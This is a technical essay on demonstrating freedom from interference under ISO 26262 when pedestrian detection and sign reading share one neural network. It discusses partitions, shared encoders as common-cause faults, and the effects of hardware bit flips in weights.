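# Freedom from interference in neural networks with shared parameters

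## What freedom from interference requires and how partitions provide it

Safety engineers have to demonstrate freedom from interference when functions of different criticality run on the same computer. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. For instance, a bug in the program that draws the dashboard must not be able to stop the program that applies the brakes. Engineers normally achieve this with partitions. A partition is an allocation of memory, processor time and communication that software outside it cannot disturb.

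Freedom from interference is harder to ensure in neural networks because one network often computes several functions from the same parameters, and it is not obvious what could serve as a partition between them. Knowing what partitions do for ordinary programs, and what they depend on, helps explain the difficulty.

The question used to come up less often in cars, because most functions had a small computer of their own. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Mauser, Zimmermann et al., 2025) reports that a traditionally built vehicle has over 100 of these control units, and that manufacturers are moving the functions onto a few powerful central computers. Driver assistance is a main reason, since computer vision needs more processing power than the small units have. Software that can kill someone if it fails then shares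 a computer with software that is not safety-critical.

### The camera example and the basic terms

A forward-facing camera might serve two functions. One detects pedestrians and passes their positions to the automatic emergency brake. The other reads speed-limit signs and shows the current limit to the driver.

Under ISO 26262, analysts give each safety goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well people could control it. Software inherits the level of the safety requirements it must fulfil. Functions that need no ASIL carry the label QM, for quality management. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, describes QM software as the product of a well-defined process but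 bars it from implementing safety-related functions.

This example assumes that pedestrian detection is ASIL B and sign reading is QM. The QM label holds only while the sign display is a convenience and the driver stays responsible for the speed. The *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) from AUTOSAR, the partnership that publishes the most widely used software architecture for vehicles, treats a speedometer that shows the wrong speed as something that can deserve an ASIL.

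Three more words need care:

- A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, where an element is any part of the system, hardware or software.
- An *error* is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one.
- A *failure* is the loss of an element's ability to do what its specification requires.

The safety consultancy exida illustrates the chain from fault to error to failure with a component that calculates vehicle speed. The fault is that the component doesn't handle an arithmetic overflow. The error is the resulting wrong number inside the component, and the failure is the invalid speed it outputs. Any element that reads this output then has a faulty input, and the chain can start again there.

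### Cascading failures, common causes and independence

A *cascading failure* is a failure of one element that causes another to fail, such as when the sign reader overwrites the list of pedestrian positions and the braking program does not brake for a child. A *common cause failure* is the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause, such as when a drop in supply voltage stops both programs.

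ISO 26262 divides *dependent failures* into these two kinds. Failures are dependent when the probability that both elements fail is not the product of their separate probabilities, so P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B). Suppose each program fails on one trip in 10,000. Both would fail on about one trip in 100 million if the failures were independent, but on one trip in 10,000 if a weak power supply caused all of them.

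```
Dependent failures of elements A and B
  |-- cascading failure:     fault in A -> A fails -> B fails
  |-- common cause failure:  one event  -> A fails and B fails

Freedom from interference = no cascading failure
                            that violates a safety requirement
Independence              = no cascading failure and no common cause failure
                            that violates a safety requirement
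```

Independence is therefore the stronger property. A shared power supply can destroy it and leave freedom from interference intact.

exida, working from the 2011 edition of the standard, draws out two consequences that people often miss. Elements can be free from interference and still have cascading failures between them, as long as no cascade violates a safety goal. If the pedestrian detector crashes and blanks the speed-limit display, something has cascaded, but a blank display breaks no safety requirement in the example. The other consequence concerns the word itself. The definition of freedom from interference contains no mention of ASIL. The clause on coexistence, however, uses "interference" for cascades that run upward, from an element with a lower ASIL or none to an element with a higher one. Two ASIL B programs can thus lack freedom from interference although, in that narrower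 sense, neither "interferes" with the other.

### The coexistence rule

When one computer holds software of different levels, ISO 26262 allows developers either to develop all of it to the highest level present or to show that the lower-level software cannot interfere with the higher-level software. AUTOSAR (2024), in its overview of functional safety measures, traces this rule to Part 6 of the standard, which covers software. The December 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* contains the general criteria for coexistence and, in a separate clause, the analysis of dependent failures. ISO has listed that edition for revision since July 2024.

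The newer of the two AUTOSAR documents extends the rule to cover protection against elements of equal as well as lower ASIL, especially where two elements jointly fulfil a requirement with a higher ASIL (ASIL decomposition). Such redundancy helps little if one element can make the other fail.

ZVEI calls the two options "Maximum ASIL Design" and "Mixed ASIL Design". In the camera example, a maximum design means developing the sign reader to ASIL B as well. This makes partitions unnecessary and probably improves the sign reader, but it takes more work. A sign reader bought from a supplier as a black box may not qualify, since the buyer cannot influence how the supplier developed it. A mixed design leaves the sign reader at QM, but it makes the architecture more complicated and loses some processor time.

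The case for a maximum design is that all the software is developed with equal rigour, so all of it can be trusted equally. ZVEI concedes that ASIL development does not eliminate software errors and that nothing in such a design stops an error from spreading. The case for a mixed design depends instead on showing that even a serious fault in the sign reader would not spread beyond it.

Engineers can make the containment argument either by preventing the interference or by detecting it and limiting its effects in time. Detection is enough only if the degraded behaviour is still safe. Either way, the protective mechanism has to meet the highest ASIL on the computer, because everything else depends on it.

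An assessor needs written evidence for all of this. According to the ZVEI guideline, the assessor uses the safety plan, safety analyses, architecture reviews, dependent failure analysis and safety case to judge whether the project has met the objectives of each clause. Hardware wears out and fails with some probability, but the guideline treats a software fault as either leading to the violation of a safety requirement or not. If it does, the developers must add a measure to address it.

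ISO 26262 sorts the possible routes of interference into memory, timing and execution, and exchange of information.

### Memory

If the sign reader writes one entry too many into its list of recognised signs, and the next address in memory holds the pedestrian positions, the extra entry overwrites position data and the brake acts on numbers that describe a sign. The other memory faults the standard lists are corrupted content, data that change while another program is reading them, and a stack (a program's scratch memory) that outgrows its space.

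The usual measure is a memory protection unit, a circuit that checks every access against a table of permitted address ranges. The table specifies whether the running program may read, write or execute in each range, and only software in the processor's privileged mode can change the table. When the sign reader attempts its stray write, the hardware blocks the access and raises an exception, and the operating system responds as the developers configured it to. Under AUTOSAR, working memory needs write protection, but read protection is optional because reading alters nothing. Peripheral devices need both, because reading an interrupt controller can acknowledge an interrupt.

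Simpler measures can be enough for ASIL A or B, and ZVEI lists several. Developers can place a known pattern between QM and ASIL memory and check it periodically, or they can store each critical value twice, once with every bit inverted, and compare the copies on reading. These methods only detect damage, so the check has to run before the damage can become dangerous. Projects at ASIL C and D typically need the protection unit, and projects at lower levels sometimes do too.

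The protection has practical gaps. Software in privileged mode is not subject to the restrictions. A protection unit inside one processor core checks only that core's memory accesses, so other cores and devices that access memory directly can bypass it. Components within the same partition are also not protected from each other, so a faulty component can overwrite the others' memory.

For memory, the evidence is concrete. An assessor can compare the table of address ranges with the architecture, check that no partition mixes levels, and ask for a test that makes the sign reader write to memory it should not. The linker, which joins compiled pieces of code, can provide further proof. In a method ZVEI describes, developers list the few ASIL functions and data that QM code may use, build a dummy module containing only those, and link the QM code against it. The linker then reports every other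 reference from QM to ASIL code as undefined.

### Timing and execution

The sign reader can also do harm without touching another program's memory. If an odd image sends it into an endless loop, the pedestrian detector may not get the processor in time. The standard's list of such faults includes blocked execution, deadlocks (programs that wait for each other forever), livelocks (programs that keep reacting to each other and make no progress), wrongly allocated processor time and faulty synchronisation.

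The AUTOSAR operating system enforces three limits on a task. An execution budget caps how long it may run, a lock budget caps how long it may hold a shared resource or keep interrupts disabled, and a minimum interval between activations stops it from starting too often. According to AUTOSAR, the operating system limits these quantities instead of simply monitoring deadlines because a program that misses its deadline may have been delayed by another program. If the pedestrian detector is late because the sign reader uses too much processor time, a budget overrun identifies the sign reader as the cause, while a missed deadline would wrongly implicate the detector.

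A watchdog adds checks from outside the program. Developers insert checkpoints into the program, and a supervising module checks whether the program reaches them often enough (alive supervision), within the permitted time of each other (deadline supervision) and in a valid order (logical supervision). Each check misses some faults. Deadline supervision compares times only when the program reaches the second checkpoint, so it never detects a program that hangs permanently between the two, and developers need another check for that case. Detection is also weak when the program has few checkpoints.

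The reaction to a detected fault can range from notifying the affected program to resetting the whole microcontroller. A reset triggered by the sign reader also stops the pedestrian detector, and AUTOSAR has removed the option of restarting a single partition, as the 2024 document notes in its change history. The resulting short outage of emergency braking may be acceptable in a vehicle with an attentive driver and a warning light, but it would be hard to defend in a vehicle without a driver.

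The evidence consists of the configured budgets, the analysis of worst-case running times behind them, the graph of permitted checkpoint sequences, and tests in which someone makes the sign reader hang and checks whether the detector still delivers on time.

### Exchange of information

Partitioned programs still have to communicate. The pedestrian detector sends its results to the brake controller, often through drivers and network software that are only QM. A message can be lost or corrupted, arrive late, twice or out of order, or reach the wrong receiver.

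End-to-end protection detects communication faults without requiring trust in anything between the sender and the receiver. The sender adds control information to the data, and the receiver checks it before using the data. A checksum reveals corruption, a counter reveals repeated, missing, inserted and reordered messages, and a timeout reveals loss and delay. Including an identifier in the checksum calculation reveals messages meant for another receiver.

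How much this detects depends on the sizes of the identifier and checksum. The oldest profile that AUTOSAR defines combines a 16-bit identifier with an 8-bit checksum. Some 65,000 identifiers therefore share 256 checksum values, and a misrouted message can pass as genuine when two identifiers produce the same checksum. Developers can avoid such collisions by using only 255 identifiers. A later profile, made for long messages, has a 32-bit checksum and sends a 32-bit identifier in the message itself. Developers have to show that their chosen profile is good enough for their network, using figures such as bit error rates, the number of nodes and the repetition rate of messages, so an assessor of communication sees quantitative evidence as well as the architecture.

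ZVEI works through an example with a steering column lock, which must never engage while the car is moving. The analysts list the ways each component's output can be wrong and the consequences of each. A reported speed of zero in a moving car is unsafe, so they require that the software pass on a zero only after the end-to-end check has succeeded. A reported speed above zero in a parked car only leaves the steering unlocked, so it needs no measure.

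End-to-end protection detects errors in how a message is transmitted, but not errors in the content the sender computed. If the pedestrian detector computes a wrong position and then a correct checksum over it, the message passes every end-to-end check. Developers can catch wrong content only with plausibility checks, such as rejecting a speed of 0 km/h reported 20 milliseconds after a speed of 100 km/h. How well these checks work depends heavily on the kind of fault developers expect.

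### The same idea in other industries

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. IEC 61508 has essentially the same rule for its own safety integrity levels. All the software must meet the highest level that any part of it needs, unless the designers show that the parts are independent in both space (memory) and time, or that any violation of this independence is controlled. Aviation has gone furthest in making partitions routine. Under ARINC 653, a standard for avionics operating systems, each partition has its own memory and fixed time windows in a repeating schedule, and partitions exchange data only through ports that the integrator configures in advance. When a partition's window ends, its program loses the processor even if it has not finished.

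### Leakage through shared hardware

Partitions reduce interference but don't eliminate it, even in ordinary software. Programs on separate cores with separate memory still share caches (small, fast stores for recently used data), the bus and the memory controller. According to AUTOSAR, one core can disturb the rest by overloading caches or memory, flooding other cores with interrupts, or getting so hot that the chip shuts down.

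Some of the studies that Mauser and colleagues review say that virtualisation guarantees isolation in both space and time. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025) dispute the claim about time in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*. They examine hypervisors that statically assign memory and devices to each virtual machine, and argue that these separate memory well but cannot fully guarantee timing while the virtual machines share the last-level cache, the bus and main memory.

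Their experiment concerns a less familiar shared part, the input-output memory management unit. It translates and checks the addresses that devices use to access memory directly, roughly as the memory protection unit does for programs, and it caches recent translations to save time. On a quad-core Arm board, the researchers had a device access more and more memory pages until the cache overflowed, which indicated that it held 64 entries. They then timed transfers while other traffic competed for the unit. When a translation was no longer in the cache, the transfer had to wait for a new lookup, and small transfers took up to 1.79 times as long.

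So the component that enforces isolation in memory also creates a way for devices to interfere with each other's timing. This result is limited evidence, though, because it comes from one board and concerns devices competing with devices, not cores with cores. The researchers also call the delays moderate and leave the effect on whole systems to later work. Still, the general mechanism is well established, and there are countermeasures. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (Benz, 2026) presents an extension of the on-chip interconnect that restores the performance of time-critical programs when accelerators congest the memory. Private cache and memory partitions also help, though they reduce speed somewhat.

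Contention of this kind delays the pedestrian detector's result but does not change it. Engineers can measure the delay, add a margin, and rely on the watchdog to catch anything longer. The contention therefore weakens the argument for freedom from interference in timing, but not in memory.

### Own code, own data, known interface

These measures all require knowing which code and which data belong to which function. The memory protection unit needs address ranges, the execution budget needs a task to apply to, and end-to-end protection needs a sender and a receiver.

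Ordinary automotive software has this structure because its developers build it in. An AUTOSAR component has private variables and internal functions, and it communicates with other components only through a declared interface. A component is also the smallest unit that developers can assign to its own partition, so partitioning at that level cannot separate an ASIL B function from a QM function in the same component. Protection between individual tasks might separate them, but operating systems are not required to offer it, and it also requires each task to have private data. ZVEI therefore asks for coherent functional blocks without unwanted links such as global variables. It warns that in older software, safety-related and other blocks are often so entangled that developers have to redesign the architecture first.

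The camera can have all of the protection described here as long as the pedestrian detector and the sign reader are separate programs, each with its own code and data, and there is a known list of what passes between them.

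## Why a shared network has no internal boundary to protect

If the pedestrian detector and the sign reader are two separate neural networks, engineers can give each its own partition, as with any other program. Often, however, a single multi-task network performs both functions. It has a large part that all the functions use and a small part for each function.

### One encoder, several heads

The large part is the shared encoder, also called a backbone. It turns the camera image into a list of numbers, the shared representation. Each function then has a head, a few further layers that turn these numbers into the function's output. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, write the encoder as F and the head for task c as D_c. With x for the image, h for the shared representation and y_c for the output, the network computes

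```
h   = F(x)
y_c = D_c(h)

                        +--> D_A --> pedestrian positions  (ASIL B)
image x --> F --> h ----|
                        +--> D_B --> speed-limit sign      (QM)
```

The image x does not appear in the formula for y_c. A head has no access to the image except through h.

Developers usually train all the parts together. They measure how wrong each function's outputs are with a number called a loss, add up the losses with a weight for each function, and adjust the network's parameters to make the total smaller:

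```
L = λ_A L_A + λ_B L_B
```

The parameters of the pedestrian head affect only L_A, and those of the sign head affect only L_B. The parameters of F affect both, so their final values are a compromise between the two functions.

Wang, Pourpanah and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, call this arrangement hard parameter sharing and describe it as the most common form of multi-task learning. It is used mainly to save computation. The encoder usually accounts for most of the computation, and a shared encoder runs only once per image. If an encoder took 20 milliseconds and each head took 2, five separate networks running one after another would need 110 milliseconds, while a shared network would need 30. Schuster (2025) makes the same point about small embedded computers, where separate networks for detection and segmentation duplicate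 calculations.

Sharing parameters can also improve performance. According to Wang and colleagues, training on several tasks lets developers use more varied data and reduces overfitting, and what the network learns for one task can help with another. For example, information about which pixels belong to the road can show a detector where vehicles are likely to be. This works only if the tasks are related. Otherwise, sharing can worsen performance on some or all of them, because the tasks pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions during training.

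Tesla presented a production example, HydraNet, at its AI Day in August 2021. The network had one backbone for the camera images and separate heads for tasks such as detecting objects, recognising traffic lights and predicting lanes.

### Foundation models share more

A multi-task network has heads, so some of its parameters serve only one function. A foundation model, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many functions, may have no such parameters. If developers adapt it through instructions, the same weights process "list the pedestrians" and "read the speed limit", and only the text of the request differs. Other methods add a small set of private weights for each function, but nearly all of the computation still uses the shared weights.

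Most foundation models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. It then repeatedly updates every vector with information from the others. In this step, called attention, the new vector z_i for token i is a weighted average of values v that the model computes from all n tokens:

```
z_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + ... + a_in v_n      (the weights add up to 1)
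```

If v_3 contains an error e, then every z_i contains the error a_i3 e. A small weight makes the error small, but the usual formula for the weights never gives exactly zero unless the developers deliberately block a connection.

An error can also change the weights. Suppose a pedestrian patch has a relevance of 4 and a sign patch a relevance of 1, so that their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If a fault raises the sign's relevance to 4, both weights become 0.5. The pedestrian patch then contributes less to the result, although its own numbers are correct. Developers can't simply remove the connections between tokens, because the context they provide makes these models more accurate.

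Many of these models also produce their output one token at a time and use each token as input for later ones. If such a model outputs the speed limit before it lists the pedestrians, a misread speed limit becomes an input to pedestrian detection.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single transformer that processes tokens from the camera and the lidar (a laser scanner) together with text tokens from the driver's requests, such as navigation or infotainment commands. In a conventional car, the infotainment system would normally be QM software in its own partition, but in this design its input takes part in the same attention steps as the sensor data.

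The researchers nevertheless present the design as a way to meet ISO 26262. They argue that separate encoders for each kind of sensor provide redundancy and that the structure enables "verifiable independence between signal paths". They don't test either claim, and they leave verifying the independence of the representations to future work. Their implementation is also evidence against independence, because it projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane and uses a single vision transformer to turn the combined data into tokens. The two sensors therefore share a component before the stage that is supposed to arbitrate between them.

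### Why partitions cannot contain an encoder error

The structural argument follows from the definitions and needs no experiment:

1. Containing a fault requires a boundary that its effects cannot cross.
2. Every head has to read h, because it has no other information about the image.
3. Memory protection can guard the stored bits of h against other software, but it cannot tell a wrong value from a right one.
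4. Therefore, when F computes a wrong h, every head receives the error as valid data.

*The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) draws boundaries around fault-containment regions. Each region is a set of subsystems that share resources that a single fault can affect, and designers assume that it fails independently of other regions. A lack of isolation between regions can invalidate this assumption, as can an erroneous message sent from a faulty region to a healthy one.

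The camera network has a problem wherever one draws the boundary. If each function consists of F and a head, the two functions lie in the same region because both use F. If F and the two heads are instead three separate regions, an error in F reaches the heads through the erroneous message h.

Partitions work well against interference along paths that no component needs. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, mentions the spacecraft Phobos I, which was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Flight control didn't need the keyboard to write there, so blocking the write would not have impaired it. In a shared network, however, the heads need h, so blocking their access to it would leave them without any input.

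Rushby also proposes that partitions should contain faults as effectively as an idealised system in which each partition has its own processor and peripherals, and all communication between partitions uses dedicated lines. If engineers built the camera network that way, with F, D_A and D_B on three processors, a wrong h would still travel along the dedicated lines to both heads, so even perfect partitioning would not solve the problem.

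This is deliberate in the theory of partitioning. Rushby considers a simpler requirement, that software in one partition must not affect the behaviour of software in another, and notes that it needs an exception for intended communication. Rushby's later slides on modular certification include this exception by requiring that what a healthy component perceives be consistent with some behaviour of the faulty components that interact with it through specified interfaces. An encoder that sends a wrong h meets this requirement, because h is the specified interface and a faulty encoder can produce a wrong value.

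Engineers can still protect h from some faults. They can give F write access and the heads read-only access, so that a stray write from the sign head fails. Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit, and a checksum can confirm that the heads received what F sent. As with end-to-end protection, none of these measures helps if the sender, F, calculated the wrong numbers.

Timing errors are easier to contain because a device can detect a message sent at the wrong moment without interpreting it. Kopetz reports fault-injection experiments that counted how often a failing component fell silent and how often it disturbed the timing of others. The ratio of silent failures to disturbances was about 50 to 1 without an error detector and about 1,000 to 1 with a guardian device next to each component. With an independent central guardian, the experimenters had seen no disturbances. A guardian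 of this kind cannot check whether h describes the image correctly.

Rushby points out that designers can make functions detect and tolerate a faulty data source, and plausibility checks do this for values such as vehicle speed. The heads could in principle check h in the same way, but nobody has a specification of which h is right for which image. A range check can catch values far outside the normal range, but it would miss an h that represents an empty road when the image contains a child, because that h is within the normal range. To detect the error, a check would need its own access to the image and its own way of interpreting it. Kopetz requires the error detector to be in a different fault-containment region from the unit it checks, which also places the check outside the shared network.

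Two of the usual methods of safety analysis have a related problem, because they assume clear boundaries between components. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail and what follows, while fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its causes. In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025) write that a traditional fault tree would represent an entire end-to-end driving model as a single node. They add that traceable relations between cause and effect do not exist in these networks. Taken literally, this is too strong, because anyone with the weights can calculate what a given error in h does to each output. The difficulty is knowing in advance which errors will occur.

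### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose h consists of only two numbers, h1 and h2, and each head computes a weighted sum of them. The pedestrian head A has weights (1, 2), so its score is h1 + 2h2. The sign head B has weights (2, −1), so its score is 2h1 − h2.

The two weight vectors are orthogonal, since 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. One might hope that this isolates the heads from each other's problems, because each looks at the representation from a different direction. But if h is off by an error e = (e1, e2), head A shifts by e1 + 2e2 and head B by 2e1 − e2:

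| Error in h | Shift of A (pedestrians) | Shift of B (signs) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0 | 0.5 |

An error of (0.3, 0) shifts the outputs of both heads even though their weight vectors are orthogonal to each other, because each head's shift depends on how its own weights align with the error. A head's output stays the same only if the error is orthogonal to that head's weights.

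A shift in h causes a detection failure only if it moves a score across its threshold. Suppose h is (0.4, 0.3), so that A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, and the camera detects a pedestrian when A is above 0.6 and a sign when B is above 0.3. An error of (−0.3, 0) lowers A to 0.7 and B to −0.1, so the camera misses the sign but still detects the pedestrian. An error of (−0.1, −0.2) lowers A to 0.5 and leaves B at 0.5, so the camera misses the pedestrian but still detects the sign. A correct speed limit on the display therefore doesn't show that h is sound.

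The pedestrian head is safe from every fault in the encoder only if every possible error satisfies e1 + 2e2 = 0 or is too small to matter. Nothing guarantees this. For instance, a fault in the unit that computes h1 changes only h1, which shifts the outputs of both heads unless one of them gives h1 a weight of zero.

Developers could impose such zeros so that A reads only h1 and B reads only h2. But the earlier layers would still compute both numbers from common intermediate values, and an error in those values could change both. Modular designs can separate earlier layers too, but separating every layer back to the image produces two networks.

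Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which reduces the average effect of an encoder error on a head's output. The output shifts most when the error points along the head's weights. An error of the same size in a random direction typically causes a shift smaller by a factor of √n, where n is the number of values in h. With 256 values, the factor is 16. Many encoder errors will therefore change no decision. However, errors caused by a design fault or a deliberately manipulated image may not point in a random direction. Real heads are also nonlinear, so the harmless directions differ from image to image, and a test on one image is weak evidence about another.

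### Common cause or cascading failure

A shared network does not necessarily violate freedom from interference, and an assessor could reasonably reject a general claim that it does.

In a plain feedforward network, data flow only from the input towards the outputs, and neither head uses the other's output. D_B does not appear in the formula for y_A, so the pedestrian positions stay the same even if the sign head produces wrong outputs. The sign head's program could still hang or write to the wrong memory address, but ordinary partitions can handle those faults.

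A fault in F, by contrast, can make both functions fail from one root cause. This common cause failure violates independence but not freedom from interference.

In the camera example, this loss of independence matters less because no safety requirement relies on the sign reader to compensate for a missed pedestrian. It would matter a great deal if the developers added a head that marks the free road surface and counted it as a backup for the pedestrian head, because ASIL decomposition allows such redundancy only between sufficiently independent elements.

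Mao and colleagues suggest that a network with several tasks can provide this kind of backup. If an attacker fools either the classification or the depth estimate of a driving model, they write, the other can still be relied on to prevent accidents. The worked example confirms that an error can leave one head unaffected. But engineers can rely on the remaining function only if they can show which faults leave it unaffected, and the shared encoder makes that hard.

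The classification also depends on what counts as an element. If the elements are the two functions, each consisting of F and a head, a fault in F is a common cause. If F is itself an element, its failure cascades to each head. ISO 26262 permits both views, since an element can be any part of the system. Treating F as a separate element is useful because it leads engineers to ask which integrity level F has.

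The coexistence rule allows engineers to develop only part of the network to ASIL B. They can develop F and the pedestrian head to ASIL B in one partition and put the sign head in a QM partition that can read h but not change it. An encoder failure then counts as a failure of the ASIL B function, and the QM head has no path to the pedestrian output during inference (the normal use of the trained network).

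Cascading interference in the strict sense can still arise in several ways. The simplest is through an encoder that was developed to the lower safety level. Suppose a supplier trains an encoder for sign reading under QM rules, and another team attaches an ASIL B pedestrian head to it. An encoder failure then cascades from the QM element to the ASIL B element. Reusing an encoder this way is realistic. In a thesis about efficiency, not safety, Schuster investigates training a network for one task, freezing its encoder and transferring it to another task.

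Outputs or intermediate values can also flow between functions. This happens in a foundation model that reads its own earlier answers and in some networks with ordinary heads. Wang and colleagues describe hybrid designs in which the heads exchange information, and "cross-stitch units" that mix the internal values of different tasks in learned proportions. If the pedestrian branch takes 90% of a value from itself and 10% from the sign branch, an error of 1 in the sign branch becomes an error of 0.1 in the pedestrian branch. Such a network can be feedforward and still have a path from one function to the other.

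Even a single head can combine a critical function with a non-critical one. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Synergistic Redundancy* that common object detectors couple detecting whether an obstacle exists with classifying what it is. Avoiding a collision requires only detecting the obstacle, yet a classification error can cause the system to miss it altogether.

Joint training can cause interference before the car is on the road. If many speed-limit signs in the training data have wrong labels, training adjusts F to fit them, and the pedestrian detector may get worse. The effect is similar to letting the QM team edit the source code of the ASIL B function. It is debatable whether this meets the definition of a cascading failure, because it can happen without the sign head ever failing in operation.

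In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) use the term entanglement for the underlying condition, in which a model encodes several concerns jointly, so changing one affects the others in ways that are hard to predict. They write about software maintenance, not run-time faults, but the problem applies directly to the integrity level of F. A claim that F meets ASIL B is credible only if the sign data and the training procedure received the same care as the pedestrian data. Freezing F before training the sign head prevents that training from changing F, though an encoder error can still reach both heads.

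| Origin of the fault | Functions it can affect | Kind of dependent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation in one head, no exchange between heads | Only that head's function | None |
| Wrong calculation in F | Both | Common cause between the functions |
| Wrong calculation in an F built to QM | Both | Also a cascade from a QM to an ASIL B element |
| Wrong sign output that the model reuses as input | Both | Cascade from sign reading to pedestrian detection |
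| Wrong sign labels in joint training | Both | Similar to a cascade, but during development |

Functions that share an encoder are not independent, even if they are partitioned, because every head receives the encoder's errors as valid data. The functions can still be free from interference during inference if three conditions hold. The encoder must meet the highest integrity level of any function that relies on it. No information can flow from a lower-level function to a higher-level one. Training for the lower-level function must either have no way to change the encoder or meet the higher level too.

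## Hardware faults in shared weights and activations

An encoder can meet the highest integrity level and still compute a wrong h if the hardware changes one of its numbers. A neutron from cosmic radiation, an alpha particle from an impurity in the chip, a dip in voltage or ageing silicon can flip a stored bit. A watchdog doesn't react because the program keeps running on time.

### Weights and activations

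The consequences of a bit flip depend on whether it changes a weight or an activation. A weight is a learned parameter, which the computer loads into memory once and then uses for every image. An activation is an intermediate value that the network computes for one image and overwrites for the next. A flipped activation therefore affects only one image, and a braking function that waits for several consecutive detections will probably ignore it. A flipped weight stays wrong until the computer reloads the weights, so at 30 images per second it is used for 108,000 images in an hour.

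A flipped weight also usually does more damage within a single image. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* that the error corrupts many of a layer's outputs at once, because a convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions in the image.

If the shared encoder holds 90% of the weights and bit flips occur at random, nine out of ten flips affect weights that both functions use, and in a foundation model nearly all of them do.

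### What one flipped bit does

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The exponent sets the order of magnitude and the mantissa the digits. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 has this effect:

```
value = ±1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

before:  1.0 × 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5               126 = 01111110
after:   1.0 × 2^(254 − 127) = 2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10^38   254 = 11111110
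```

Other flips in the same weight have much smaller effects. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 1.0, and flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes only the eighth decimal place. Practically all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 causes the same kind of large error.

In the two-number example from the previous section, h was (0.4, 0.3), the pedestrian score was h1 + 2h2 = 1.0, and the sign score was 2h1 − h2 = 0.5. Suppose the encoder obtains h1 by multiplying an earlier value of 0.8 by the weight of 0.5. After the flip, h1 is about 1.4 × 10³⁸. The pedestrian score becomes 1.4 × 10³⁸ and the sign score 2.7 × 10³⁸, far above their thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3. The camera now reports a pedestrian and a sign whenever the earlier value is above zero, even if the road is empty.

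If the flipped weight is negative, h1 becomes an enormous negative number instead. Many encoders then apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. With h1 at 0, the pedestrian score is 0.6 and the sign score is −0.3. Neither exceeds its threshold, so the camera misses both. Real representations have many more values and often still work when one is set to zero. This fits a finding in *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) that flips in positive weights are more dangerous.

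Sometimes values exceed what the number format can hold and become infinity or "not a number". Software can easily check for these and switch to a fallback. The more dangerous outcome is silent data corruption, where the network outputs a wrong answer that looks like any other.

The number format matters a great deal. The table shows what 0.5 becomes when its top exponent bit flips or, for the integer format, its top bit:

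| Format | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 of them exponent) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 of them exponent) | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer, in a layer with weights from −1 to 1 | about −0.5 |

Developers often convert a network's weights to 8-bit integers to save memory and time, and this also limits how far one bit flip can move a weight. However, the scale factors that turn the integers back into real numbers usually remain in floating point, so a flip can still change a scale factor by a large amount and distort the whole group of weights that uses it.

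### Random faults

Random faults are relevant to failure rates because the faults that radiation and ageing cause aren't targeted. Geissler and colleagues injected random faults. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) did the same in a small language model, and *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026) did so in YOLOP, a driving network with a shared backbone and three heads.

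| Experiment | Model and format | Fault | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler and colleagues | Three image classifiers, 32-bit floating point | One random bit in a weight | 10 runs of 10,000 | 1.8–2.4% of images misclassified |
| Geissler and colleagues | Same | One random bit in an activation | 10 runs of 10,000 | 1.3–1.6% of images misclassified |
| Liu and Chen | OPT-125M, 8-bit integer weights | Each bit flips with probability 0.0003 | 500 | Collapse in 26 trials (5.2%) |
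| Munir | YOLOP, floating point | Noise on a diagonal pattern of weights in one layer | 385 | Beyond limits: lane-line overlap 19%, drivable-area overlap 4.4%, detection consistency 5.7% |

In the image classifiers, more than 99% of the misclassifications from weight faults came from flips in the top exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32, so more than half of the flips there must have caused a misclassification.

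This helps reconcile the low rates with an older, more alarming result from Hong and colleagues. They examined 19 image classifiers and estimated that, in most of them, 40 to 50% of the weights contain a bit whose flip reduces accuracy by more than a tenth. They tested every bit in eight small networks and sampled 20,000 weights in each of the five largest. If half of the weights have one such bit among their 32, about 1.5% of all bits are dangerous. The two results are based on different measures of failure, but the rates are in the same range.

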